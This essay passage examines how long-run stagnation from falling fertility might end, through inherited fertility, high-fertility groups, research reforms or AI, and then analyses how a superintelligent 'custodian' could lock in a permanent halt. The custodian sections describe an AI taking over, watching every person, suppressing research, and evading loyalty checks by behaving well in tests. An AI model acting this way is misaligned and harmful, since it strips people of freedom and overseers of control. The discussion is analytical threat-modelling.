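Fertility could also recover without any policy or general change of mind if people who want many children pass that wish on. Because large families contribute more children to the next generation, the share of people who want many children should then grow over time.

Geruso and Spears illustrate a fertility rate of 1.66 with nine women who have 15 children in total. One woman has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three. The women have 1.67 children on average, but the average child comes from a family with 2.07 children ((2×1 + 10×2 + 3×3) / 15), because larger families account for more of the children. The woman with three, for example, is the mother of a fifth of them. If daughters had exactly as many children as their mothers, fertility would rise from 1.67 to 2.07, just above replacement, in a single generation.

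Real daughters resemble their mothers only weakly in this respect. If they inherit a tenth of the 0.4 difference, fertility rises by 0.04 in the first generation. What happens next depends on how the inheritance works:

- If the gains accumulate, as they can when selection acts on genes, each generation starts from the level that the last one reached. Fertility then passes 2.05 after about ten generations, or five if daughters inherit a fifth of the difference.
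- If schools, media and the job market keep pulling each generation back towards the same norm, the gains mostly disappear. Fertility settles at about 1.71, or 1.77 if daughters inherit a fifth of the difference, and the population keeps shrinking.

Researchers who expect a rebound generally assume that gains in fertility accumulate. Collins and Page (2019), in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future*, replaced the UN's assumption of a fixed long-run fertility rate with a model in which fertility is heritable. Fertility rose over time in their model, and their projected world population was larger than the UN's. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in Fertility across Generations*, modelled a cultural version, in which children acquire lifestyles from their parents and from others. Fertility rose there too, but it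 could stay low if new lifestyles kept appearing fast enough. Modern societies have produced new lifestyles quickly, so if a stagnant society produced fewer, as it might, selection for higher fertility would become more effective.

Geruso and Spears cite Tom Vogl's finding that, in populations with fertility below three, differences in family size today raise average fertility by 4 per cent. That would raise fertility from 1.66 to about 1.73, which they conclude would not be enough to escape depopulation. They are right if the increase happens once, but an increase of 4 per cent in every generation would bring fertility above 2.05 in six generations. Vogl's figure therefore can't settle the question without evidence on whether the effect builds up over generations.

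In *Perpetually Declining Population?*, Jeff Kaufman (2023), who blogs as jefftk, expects a stronger desire for children to spread genetically long before births fall to 10 million a year. He argues that before reliable contraception, a desire for sex was enough to produce children, so selection for wanting children was weak. Now that people can have sex without having children, those who strongly want children have more of them. This change could already be under way in every group that demographers study and be hidden because other forces are lowering average birth rates faster.

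Kaufman acknowledges that he is not an expert and that his argument could fail. Biology might have little influence on family size, or it might only push people from no children to one. A few dozen generations might also be too few. There are only about fifteen between now and 2445, so his argument requires fairly strong selection and gains that accumulate.

### When does a high-fertility group grow?

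Hanson expects the rebound to come from culture. He predicts an economic decline and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, beginning in about forty years. He expects population to fall and then rise again as insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, make up more of it. He argues that these groups would lose little by resisting innovation in a world without any. He compares them with the Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

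For this to work, members must have enough children and enough of those children must stay. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, dispute the idea that high-fertility types must inevitably take over. Parents with large families may still produce too few children who want large families themselves. With replacement at 2.05, a group that gains no converts grows only if

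(fertility ÷ 2.05) × share of children who stay > 1

Suppose women in a high-fertility group have six children each and 85 per cent of those children stay in the group. Each generation is then 2.49 times as large as the one before. If other women have 1.66 children each, the rest of the population shrinks to 81 per cent of its size each generation, not counting people who join it from the group. A group that starts as 0.01 per cent of the world's population, or about 820,000 people today, would make up half of it after about 230 years.

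The table gives the results for other values, assuming that a generation lasts 27 years and that people who leave then have as many children, on average, as everyone else.

| Children per woman | Share who stay | Size of each generation relative to the last | Time for the group to grow from 0.01% to half of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 2.49 | about 230 years |
| 4 | 85% | 1.66 | about 360 years |
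| 3 | 85% | 1.24 | about 620 years |
| 2.5 | 85% | 1.04 | about 1,190 years |
| 4 | 60% | 1.17 | never; levels off near 32% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 0.73 | never; shrinks |

In the last case, mothers in the group have far more children than outsiders do, but the group shrinks faster than the rest of the population because so many of its children leave. A group whose women average 2.5 children must keep at least 82 per cent of them to maintain its numbers.

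World population can start growing well before the group becomes a majority. In the most favourable case, yearly births fall for about 180 years, to around 30 per cent of their starting level, and then rise. The decline would never reach the point that worries Geruso and Spears.

But that case requires a group to keep its habits for more than two centuries while growing from under a million people to nearly two billion. Geruso and Spears doubt that this is realistic. They argue that social pressure may hold a small community together, but that it is unclear how it would discipline hundreds of millions of people, or where they would all live without changing their ways. What counts as high fertility has also fallen, from six children to 2.5. In India, fertility fell in all sixteen groups that Geruso, Spears and their colleagues defined by religion, region and education. Researchers who have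 measured how strongly children follow their parents' family size have found the link too weak for high-fertility groups to make much difference.

A 2015 simulation by Warren, as reported by Geruso and Spears, suggests a slower rebound. A small subgroup with consistently very high fertility might eventually raise world fertility above replacement, but its effect would still be modest in 2300 and would take about seven centuries to become major. If fertility elsewhere stayed at 1.66 children per woman, yearly births outside the subgroup would by then be between one and two million. Humanity would have to survive for a long time with a small population, which could leave it more vulnerable to extinction.

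Hanson does not think such a rebound would be easy. He notes that lasting insular groups with high fertility are rare, and that many past cultures that recognised low fertility as a problem failed to solve it. But his forecast requires only a few groups to succeed, whereas a recovery through public policy would have to change the choices of most people in the world.

### Would a larger population do more research?

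None of this evidence shows a barrier that would keep birth rates low for thousands of years, so higher birth rates remain a possible way out of stagnation. But no country in the cohort record has recovered, no government has a method that works, and selection would probably take centuries if it worked at all. A society that needed more people within the next hundred years could not rely on a recovery in birth rates.

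A rebound might also fail to restart progress. In Jones's equation, each additional person is a source of ideas. That would be a poor description of a community that rejects new technology or ends schooling early. If such communities supplied all the growth, the population could double several times without adding any researchers. Hanson expects these communities to discard many of the values and innovations that people now cherish.

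Research could recover through the people who leave the group, even if nobody inside it took part. With six children per woman and 85 per cent staying, those who leave and their descendants eventually make up about a fifth of the population, and their numbers grow as fast as the group's. With four children and 60 per cent staying, about two-thirds of the population lives outside the group, and the total still grows by about 0.6 per cent a year. A group that loses many of its children might therefore do more for research than a stricter one that grows faster, provided that universities and laboratories still exist for those children to join.

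A strict group that became a majority could also gain control of schools and governments. If it used that control to ban research, human rulers would then be enforcing the stagnation.

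## Could new institutions or discoveries restart progress with fewer people?

A society with few births could still revive progress if more of its people did research, if each researcher achieved more, or if machines took over the work. Governments and universities know some ways to help people do more and better research, but nobody has yet built a machine that can entirely replace human researchers.

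### How much untapped talent is there?

Many people who could do research never get the chance. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), the economists Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues matched US patents to tax records. Children of the richest 1 per cent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. The economists estimated that the country would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. The real potential is probably smaller, since some of the gap may reflect differences in preference rather than opportunity.

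Brink Lindsey of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, proposes a worldwide search for these "missing Einsteins". He also wants China, India and Africa to do more of the world's research, and rich countries to admit more immigrants and help them reach the top of their fields.

If reforms like these quadrupled research effort everywhere, knowledge would level off at about 2.9 times its starting level instead of 1.9 in the earlier example from Jones's model, where the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. If society waited 300 years before making them, knowledge would level off at only about 2.2 times its starting level, because most of the people who could have benefited would already have lived and died. After these delayed reforms, growth would jump from 0.04 to 0.16 per cent a year, then sink back to 0.04 per cent within about 190 years.

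The same late reforms would achieve more if the population also stopped shrinking. Knowledge could then grow without a ceiling, and it would double in about 1,500 years instead of about 5,900.

The share of people in research can't rise forever. The philosopher William MacAskill gives figures on this in the *End Notes* to his 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*. He estimates that the share has grown about 30-fold since 1800, roughly threefold before 1930 and ninefold since. The United States spent 3.1 per cent of its GDP on research and development in 2019, but firms in one survey reported that such figures captured only 55 per cent of their innovation costs, so the true share may be nearer 6 per cent. Another 30-fold rise would require 180 per cent of the economy. Even if the share rose only fast enough to offset a population decline of 0.5 per cent a year, research would take up the whole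 economy after about 560 years.

Better funding rules have a similar limit. They would let each researcher find more ideas, which in Jones's model has the same effect as adding researchers. MacAskill thinks that more efficient scientific institutions would be very unlikely to raise the growth rate permanently. He gives the example of a reform that raises growth from 1.5 to 2 per cent a year for a century, which he says would already be enormously difficult. People would end the century about 63 per cent richer than without the reform, and they would keep that advantage, but it would stop growing.

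Lindsey calls such measures stopgaps. The United States, at least, still has a lot of room for them, because its federal research spending as a share of GDP is about a third of its peak during the Apollo programme. But research only raises living standards if people put the results to use. Lindsey gives the example of the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that Greek craftsmen built more than 2,000 years ago to calculate the positions of the Sun and Moon. They apparently never thought of using the same techniques for mechanical clocks. He worries that a cautious society could likewise keep inventing things but block their wider use, for instance by making permission to build slow and costly to get.

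### One society could end a global halt

Progress stops worldwide only if every society stagnates at the same time. MacAskill therefore argues that stagnation would probably end. As long as societies differ and their cultures keep changing, one of them should eventually favour growth, and the others would then copy it or fall behind.

The Islamic world offers a historical parallel. Its scientific progress slowed markedly between 1200 and 1400, although historians disagree about exactly when and by how much. Europe later advanced without the Islamic world. Ahmet Kuru, whom MacAskill quotes, estimates that Ottoman presses printed around 50,000 copies of books in the eighteenth century, compared with a billion in Europe.

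A restart could take a very long time. In the notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill writes that without artificial general intelligence, we should expect cultures to keep changing over many thousands of years, and that a culture that restarts growth will eventually emerge. But at the rate of decline in the earlier example, humanity would die out in about 4,600 years, so such a culture might emerge too late.

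A society that valued research highly would still slow down again if its number of researchers stayed constant. A Happier World, a video channel that has summarised MacAskill's chapter on stagnation, illustrates this with his assumption that each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next four take 40, 160, 640 and 2,560 years. To sustain rapid growth, the society would need a growing population or some other source of researchers. MacAskill's argument gives good reason to expect that somebody would try to restart progress, but weaker reason to expect the attempt to succeed.

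The argument also assumes that many different societies will exist. Robin Hanson, who predicts a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, worries that this diversity is disappearing. Thousands of local cultures once tried different ways of life, and those that did badly shrank or copied their neighbours. He thinks that people around the world, especially elites, now share so many values that humanity is close to having a single culture. If that culture turned against growth, there might be no rival left to reveal the mistake.

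MacAskill shares some of this concern. He writes in his notes that most countries are moving towards Western values, though at different speeds, and should eventually converge if the trend continues. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* quotes a passage in which he compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when rival philosophies competed before the culture became more rigid. He warns that technological advances could end today's diversity too.

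Progress is much more likely to restart if many societies try independently. Suppose each of ten societies has a 5 per cent chance of restarting progress in any century. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds in the first century is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If all ten share one culture and make the same choices, the probability is 5 per cent.

They might also be separate societies that face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that something permanently prevents all of them from restarting progress, and that otherwise each has a 10 per cent chance of restarting it per century. Averaged over both possibilities, each society's chance in the first century is still 5 per cent.

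| Situation | Chance of a restart within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent societies | 40% | 99% | about 250 years |
| One shared culture | 5% | 40% | about 2,000 years |
| Ten societies that may share a permanent obstacle | 33% | 50% | no restart in half of cases |

In the last case, having ten societies helps a lot in the first century but can't raise the long-run chance above 50 per cent. Low fertility could be such an obstacle, since it has spread through countries with very different governments and religions. Running out of easy ideas could be another, since it would affect everyone.

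Lindsey is less worried than Hanson. He thinks capitalism has had no serious rival since the fall of communism and that this has reduced experiments with new institutions. He believes this slows progress but is not fatal, and he expects institutions to diversify again eventually.

Special economic zones, where governments try out rules that differ from those in the rest of the country, suggest why the number of attempts matters. Income per person in Shenzhen, China's best-known zone, rose from $122 in 1980 to $29,498 in 2019. On average, though, these zones have not grown faster than the countries around them, according to MacAskill's notes. If most experiments achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, a world that tries only one is likely to miss the good ones. Once an experiment succeeds, a shared culture may even help by making it easier for others to copy.

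### Could machines replace researchers?

Some discoveries could increase the number of researchers without more births. Lindsey suggests that treatments for ageing might extend prime working life, now ages 25 to 54, to as late as 114. If births were falling by 0.5 per cent a year, the workforce would eventually be about 3.5 times as large as without the treatments. It would still shrink by 0.5 per cent a year, so knowledge would still have a ceiling, though a higher one.

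AI that did research could remove the ceiling. Lindsey points out that people could then build as many AI researchers as they wanted. In Jones's model, it wouldn't matter whether research effort came from people or computers.

AI already does some parts of research far faster than people can. The IMF's *We Must Change the Nature of Growth* (2024) gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Finding the shape of one protein could once take an entire PhD, but AlphaFold can calculate millions of shapes in minutes. Turning a protein's shape into a new drug still takes other work, including trials in patients.

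The parts of research that AI can't do may determine how much it speeds up progress. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work in every research project instantly and people have to do the rest. The same number of people can then complete ten times as many projects, but the number of projects still depends on the number of people. If the population is shrinking, progress would have the same ceiling as with the tenfold rise in research effort considered earlier, 3.9 times the starting level. If AI did 99 per cent of the work, the ceiling would be about 8.4 times the starting level. Progress could continue indefinitely only if the human share kept falling towards zero.

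Lindsey draws on a 2019 paper in which the economists Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones argue that as automated work becomes cheap, it accounts for a smaller share of the economy, and growth increasingly depends on essential tasks that remain hard to improve. Lindsey concludes that incomplete automation could still free innovation from its dependence on population, but without the explosive growth that some people predict. The examples above suggest that ending this dependence would require automation to keep spreading to the remaining tasks.

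### Would AI arrive in time?

AI might prevent a long halt rather than end one, because the world's population has not yet peaked and research would take much longer to dwindle. Lindsey notes that many people believe artificial general intelligence is imminent. If they are right, and it learns to do all research, stagnation might never begin. Geruso and Spears are less confident, and warn that depopulation might outpace new technology.

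But if a society has already stagnated for 300 years, AI must have proved much harder to develop than optimists expected, governments must have banned it, or people must have lost the ability to make it. Any of these would make AI a less promising way to restart progress.

In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner doubts that anyone can forecast fertility or other social trends beyond the point where AI dominates the economy. Even if superintelligence is impossible for now, he thinks billions of robots with human-level intelligence might do almost all the work. People might then have fewer children because they have many other amusements, or they might make large families the centre of their lives.

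MacAskill writes that if we had artificial general intelligence, we wouldn't be stagnating. This is true of undirected stagnation, but in the same note he says that such AI could make a lock-in of values permanent. A system that could do all scientific research might also be able to monitor every laboratory and stop work it didn't allow. The discovery that would do most to let progress continue with fewer people could therefore also allow a custodian to enforce a halt.

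### What a smaller society might lose

New institutions and inventions depend on existing skills and industries, which a shrinking population might not be able to maintain. Geruso and Spears describe several ways the population could lose them, but stress that this only "might" happen.

Fewer people could mean less specialisation. In a large economy, a person can spend a whole career on one kind of molecule because enough other people grow food, build instruments and buy the resulting drugs. Geruso and Spears think that a much smaller world could probably still make toasters, but they doubt that it could be relied on to develop something like the Covid-19 mRNA vaccines. A world with a hundredth of today's population would almost certainly have fewer molecular biologists, but it is conjecture that it would have too few to develop such vaccines.

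Some projects also have fixed costs, which don't fall when fewer people share them. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took a quarter of a century to plan and build, employed thousands of scientists and engineers from dozens of countries, and cost nearly $5 billion. That is about 60 cents for each person alive today, but would be about $500 each in a world of ten million people. Geruso and Spears calculate that, if incomes per person were the same, a 0.1 per cent tax on ten billion people would raise more money than a 50 per cent tax on ten million.

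A world of ten million people would be an extreme case, however. Geruso and Spears suggest that a complex economy might be hard to sustain once births fall to 10 million a year, but roughly a billion people would still be alive at that point. That is similar to the world population in 1800, and they could be far better educated. If they moved closer together, as Lindsey suggests people might in a shrinking world, many specialised industries could still have enough workers and customers.

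But past populations are an imperfect guide, as MacAskill explains in his notes. He credits the researcher Matthew van der Merwe with pointing out that a population that has always been small differs from one shrunk by a catastrophe. MacAskill was healthy at six, when he weighed twenty kilograms, but he would surely die if his weight fell to that now. A modern economy might likewise depend on a scale that earlier economies never needed. But a gradual decline, unlike a sudden catastrophe, would give people time to adapt.

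The best-known example of a small population losing skills comes from Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whom MacAskill quotes, reports that Tasmanians then gradually lost complex tools. They stopped making bone tools about 3,500 years ago. They also stopped eating fish, once an important part of their diet, and reacted with disgust when Captain Cook's men offered them fresh fish in 1777.

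Henrich argues that a small, isolated group has fewer skilled people to learn from, so each generation copies some techniques less well. The archaeological record shows that tools and foods disappeared, but it can't by itself show why. For example, Tasmanians might have stopped making some tools because they no longer wanted fish. They also had no writing and no contact with other societies, whereas a shrinking modern world would have libraries, recordings and trade. Geruso and Spears acknowledge that better information technology might more than offset the loss of knowledge from depopulation.

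Written instructions may not be enough to preserve tacit skills, which people learn mainly by practising beside someone who has them. If the last experienced workers in an industry retired without training successors, later generations might have to rediscover much of what those workers knew, even with the manuals.

Hiroshima's recovery after 1945 shows that rebuilding is much easier when skills survive elsewhere. The atomic bomb destroyed much of the city, but its population had passed its pre-war level by 1955. The rest of Japan still had builders, engineers and functioning industries. If a skill disappeared worldwide, no other region could supply it.

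A shrinking market could be a particular problem for AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and it depends on thousands of suppliers. Nobody knows how small the world market could become before such a supply chain failed, or whether simpler chips would be good enough for AI research. A society that had stopped making advanced chips might need human researchers and engineers to rebuild much of that industry before AI could take over their work.

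## How could a superintelligent custodian close every way out?

A custodian would look out for every possible source of progress and block it. After stopping one attempt to end the stagnation, it would prepare for others like it. Nobody does this in undirected stagnation, though some people may resist a particular reform. A government may offer parents more money, or a town may open a laboratory, and if the attempt fails, the failure doesn't make the next one any harder.

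Without such an opponent, repeated attempts to restart progress are likely to succeed eventually. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of fifty succeeds is 99.5 per cent. But a custodian might learn enough from each failed attempt to halve the chance of the next, so that the chances run 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on. Even an endless series of attempts would then have only about a 19 per cent chance of success, nearly all of it from the first four. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect an AI-based institution to learn in roughly this way. They accept that its AIs would sometimes make mistakes, but argue that it could adapt after each mistake it noticed.

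### What would the custodian have to control?

A custodian that controlled research could let the population grow, since more births would not end the halt by themselves. The main drawback for the custodian would be having more people to watch.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider an extreme precaution, in which a loyal AI watches each person at all times. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight high-end AI chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing speed of a human brain. Renting them constantly would cost $87,600 a year per person, or about $700 trillion for 8.2 billion people, which is several times the world's yearly economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slower rate, the cost would fall to about $400 per person a year after three decades. Today's chips are approaching physical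 limits, so prices may not keep falling that fast, although AI could speed up the search for better chips.

Such an institution could probably stay in power with much less surveillance. It would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving its territory, for example by settling another planet. It might also have to stop certain ideas from spreading, but Finnveden and his co-authors think their spread is fairly unlikely to matter, because a population can't overthrow a much stronger ruler just by disagreeing with it.

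The custodian could also let people found towns, churches and schools, as long as it applied the same ban to them all and let none become an independent power. Many different societies would then help recovery very little, because they would all face the same obstacle.

Discoveries might be the hardest to control, depending on how much the custodian wanted to stop. A custodian that ran the economy could withhold the instruments, materials and energy that most experimental science needs, but mathematicians need little more than paper. To prevent new theorems, the custodian would have to monitor what people wrote and said. It would be far easier to let people prove theorems and stop them from building anything with the results. Human knowledge would then keep growing in a few fields without increasing what people could do.

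### Why did earlier rulers fail to stop change?

Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies as they were, and none has managed it for long. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes, which tried to control nearly all of life and remake human behaviour, were bound to be short-lived or ended by accident. He thinks most of the evidence suggests they could have lasted much longer.

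Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war that its generals had been reluctant to risk. Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan argues that these two regimes changed because their leaders died and some of the successors wanted something different. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew until the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided the collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job.

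Successors lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact with the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals, which might eventually be able to remove it at little risk. Totalitarianism would therefore be most stable if it covered the whole world.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall in that time, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, but the 250-fold difference shows how important he thinks outside competition is. The historical evidence is also thin, because the collapses in the Soviet bloc were connected and he counts them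 as basically one data point.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman draw on Caplan and add more causes of change:

- Foreign powers can intervene. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.
- New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread.
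- Soldiers and police can join a rebellion or stand aside while others rebel.

They argue that AI could remove each of these causes and the problem of succession. An AI need not age or die. A world institution has no foreign neighbours. If it is already dominant, a new technology is unlikely to enable a weak group to overthrow it. If loyal AIs do all the work that keeps the institution running, including policing and defence, it no longer depends on people who might change sides.

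The custodian would probably have to close all four ways out. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators presumably lose power for other reasons before old age removes them. Caplan's emphasis on succession fits Stalin and Mao, who held power until they died, better than it fits dictators in general.

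### Storing a goal for a million years

To keep up a ban indefinitely, the custodian would need a goal that didn't change. Human institutions preserve their goals mostly in writing, which doesn't settle cases the writers never imagined. We can't ask the Bible's writers about modern technology, for example. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could instead store a whole AI mind that had spent a long time learning what its makers meant and discussing difficult cases with them. Thousands of years later, the institution could start up an unchanged copy and ask whether, say, a new design of plough broke the ban.

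Computers can store such a mind without gradual loss because they represent everything in discrete digits, which makes it possible to correct errors exactly. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote on each digit. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, three copies give the wrong answer only when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

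With five copies, at least three must be wrong:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | about 1 in 2.9 million |

If the 1 per cent is the chance of an error in a year, and the custodian compares the copies every year and repairs the faulty ones, a digit lasts about 3,400 years on average with three copies and 2.9 million years with seven. A mind would contain an enormous number of digits, so it would need more protection, but each additional pair of copies makes errors about 30 times rarer. Real hardware is also far more reliable than this example assumes, and some methods protect data more efficiently than simple copying.

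The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. An earthquake or a meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the custodian would have to spread them around the world. Only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

Voting can't correct a mistake that all the copies share. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that every copy misunderstands a case in the same way, the chance of a wrong decision is at least 0.1 per cent, however many copies vote. Error correction would also preserve a cruel or foolish goal as reliably as a good one.

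### Could the custodian's values drift?

A custodian could store its original goal perfectly and still stop acting on it. To deal with the world, its working AIs would have to learn, and learning might change their goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experience can shift them. AI values might work the same way.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe several precautions:

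- For an important decision, the institution could start up the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its judgment.
- It could brief several copies of the original in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, something irrelevant would be influencing them.
- It could regularly reset AIs that do routine work to a state it had already tested. AIs with less experience could supervise any that needed long experience for their jobs.
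- It could put AIs through simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

If an argument or piece of information kept making the copies disagree, a very cautious institution could settle for a safe but imperfect decision and keep its AIs away from the subject in future.

These checks could miss a disloyal AI that behaved well in every test and misbehaved only when it saw something the testers were unable to produce. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets something nobody could have tested, and reading its computations directly. They are unsure how far anyone will be able to interpret such computations, and they admit that they have not found and ruled out every possible source of drift.

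They also assume AI of roughly human ability, so the testing AIs are at least as capable as the ones they test. A superintelligent custodian could meet that condition by checking itself against earlier copies of equal ability. But if it kept improving itself, it might create successors it couldn't fully understand. It would then face its own version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. It could avoid this problem by never building anything more capable than itself.

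*AGI and Lock-in* leaves open whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. A custodian that had taken over wouldn't need to share its makers' goals, but its copies would have to keep cooperating. The paper warns that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Copies of an AI with similarly self-centred goals might also come into conflict.

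Robin Hanson doubts that minds that last would keep the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a lot. Individual people also change their values within a lifetime. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots", meaning it gradually stops working well.

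Firms and nations are imperfect comparisons for a custodian, because new people keep joining them and they can't consult an exact copy of their founders. Software often fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, or because its owners want it to do something new. A custodian could avoid this by keeping its own hardware and programs unchanged. But hardware wears out, so it would have to make identical parts forever and maintain the mines, factories and power stations needed to produce them. Hanson is right that immortality alone doesn't keep values stable. The case for stability depends on whether resets and checks would work, and nobody has tried them for anywhere near long enough to know.

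### How stagnation helps the custodian

If the world changes less, the custodian has less to learn and its values have fewer opportunities to drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are therefore especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely during that time.

Caplan similarly argues that human dictators would find "avoid all change" an easier rule to follow than one that bans only the changes that might threaten the regime. In the twentieth century, a dictatorship that followed this rule would have fallen behind its rivals, but a custodian with no rivals could follow it safely. It might therefore halt progress even if stagnation was never its aim. For instance, an AI that wanted only to keep people safe could decide that new technology threatened its ability to do so.

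Limited foresight also matters less in a static world. Even a superintelligence probably couldn't forecast the weather years ahead, or predict every choice that billions of people would make. But if the same situations kept recurring, it could correct its mistakes without foreseeing much. A serious plot would also give it many chances to intervene. If a plan needed ten separate steps and each had a 50 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan would escape notice about once in a thousand attempts.

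A world with people in it would never be completely static, though. Over ten thousand years, languages, religions, family customs and human genes would change. The custodian would have to keep learning in order to understand what people were saying and whether it broke the ban. It could reduce the need to learn by freezing culture as well as technology, but that would require much closer control of everyday life.

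The custodian might also change its mind. Finnveden and his co-authors consider it possible that careful moral reflection would lead very different minds to similar conclusions. If so, a custodian that kept thinking about ethics might decide that the ban was wrong and lift it. A custodian determined to maintain the halt might therefore have to refuse to investigate certain philosophical questions, and part of its own thinking would stagnate too.

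### Rulers who never die and subjects who agree

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, a research organisation, William MacAskill describes other ways that a regime could last. He imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate his personality closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would have needed no successor, and his generals would all have shared his values. The copies might still have competed for power, since Stalin was unwilling to share it.

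MacAskill also expects that a future dictatorship might not need to force people to obey. Most new minds would probably be AIs, whose preferences their makers could choose, and parents or governments might eventually choose the preferences of human children too. He thinks people in such a dictatorship would be much more likely to support the regime than to secretly hate it, because someone would have designed them that way. A ruler who knew that nobody would ever rebel would not need surveillance.

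Caplan similarly suggested in 2008 that a technologically advanced state could take over human reproduction and raise loyal citizens in its own institutions. Sceptics would soon have very little chance of reaching top positions. He notes that such a regime might be much less violent than earlier ones, since people would want to do what it asked.

If a custodian could design children's convictions, a rise in births would only produce more supporters of the halt. But the custodian would still need surveillance unless the design were extremely reliable. A failure rate of one in a million would leave about 8,200 potential rebels in a population of 8.2 billion. Nobody can yet choose a child's convictions, and Caplan says only that genes have a significant influence on political orientation.

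A ruler wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years. It uses that time to secure another twenty years, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone knew how to make a regime permanent. If the chance of losing power were 10 per cent in the first period and halved in each later one, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing it, whereas at a constant 10 per cent per period it would almost certainly fall eventually.

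### Rivals, disasters and aliens

All these methods work much better for a ruler without serious rivals. Hanson points out that it is easy to imagine immortals competing, and that bacteria, which people until recently thought were immortal, compete fiercely. To stop progress everywhere, a custodian would need to dominate the world as well as outlive its opponents.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution that already had uncontested military and economic dominance could guard against rivals by building far more loyal AIs than there were humans or disloyal AIs, and using them to detect threats early. It would also have to ban any AI more capable than its own, or at least keep its own at the frontier, because a weaker AI might not understand what a stronger one was planning. They are less sure about cybersecurity, since a successful hack might do more damage if power were centralised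 than if it were spread across many separate systems.

It is much less clear how one AI would gain such dominance. Hanson thinks the only scenario that could even remotely produce it is a single AI improving so fast that it soon surpasses everyone else combined, and he has long doubted that this will happen. Caplan considers it highly implausible that the first country to make an AI breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to take over the world, because modern communications would spread it.

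Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, takes a position between these sceptics and MacAskill. He thinks technology could remove many sources of change, including death, natural events and a government's inability to monitor its people. He is less confident about competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad. But competition might end if the first society to automate research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up territory, or if new settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack.

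Two of these possibilities could leave the world with several custodians. Each might halt progress among its own people, but it could hardly stop developing its own technology while it feared the others. People in one territory might also learn that people elsewhere had more freedom. A permanent worldwide halt would therefore require either a single custodian or an agreement that all the custodians could enforce. MacAskill thinks AI could make such agreements possible, if each side could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey the treaty.

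Natural disasters are a smaller threat. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that an AI civilisation would be much safer. It wouldn't catch human diseases, and it could use nuclear power or stored energy if dust from an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption blocked sunlight for several years.

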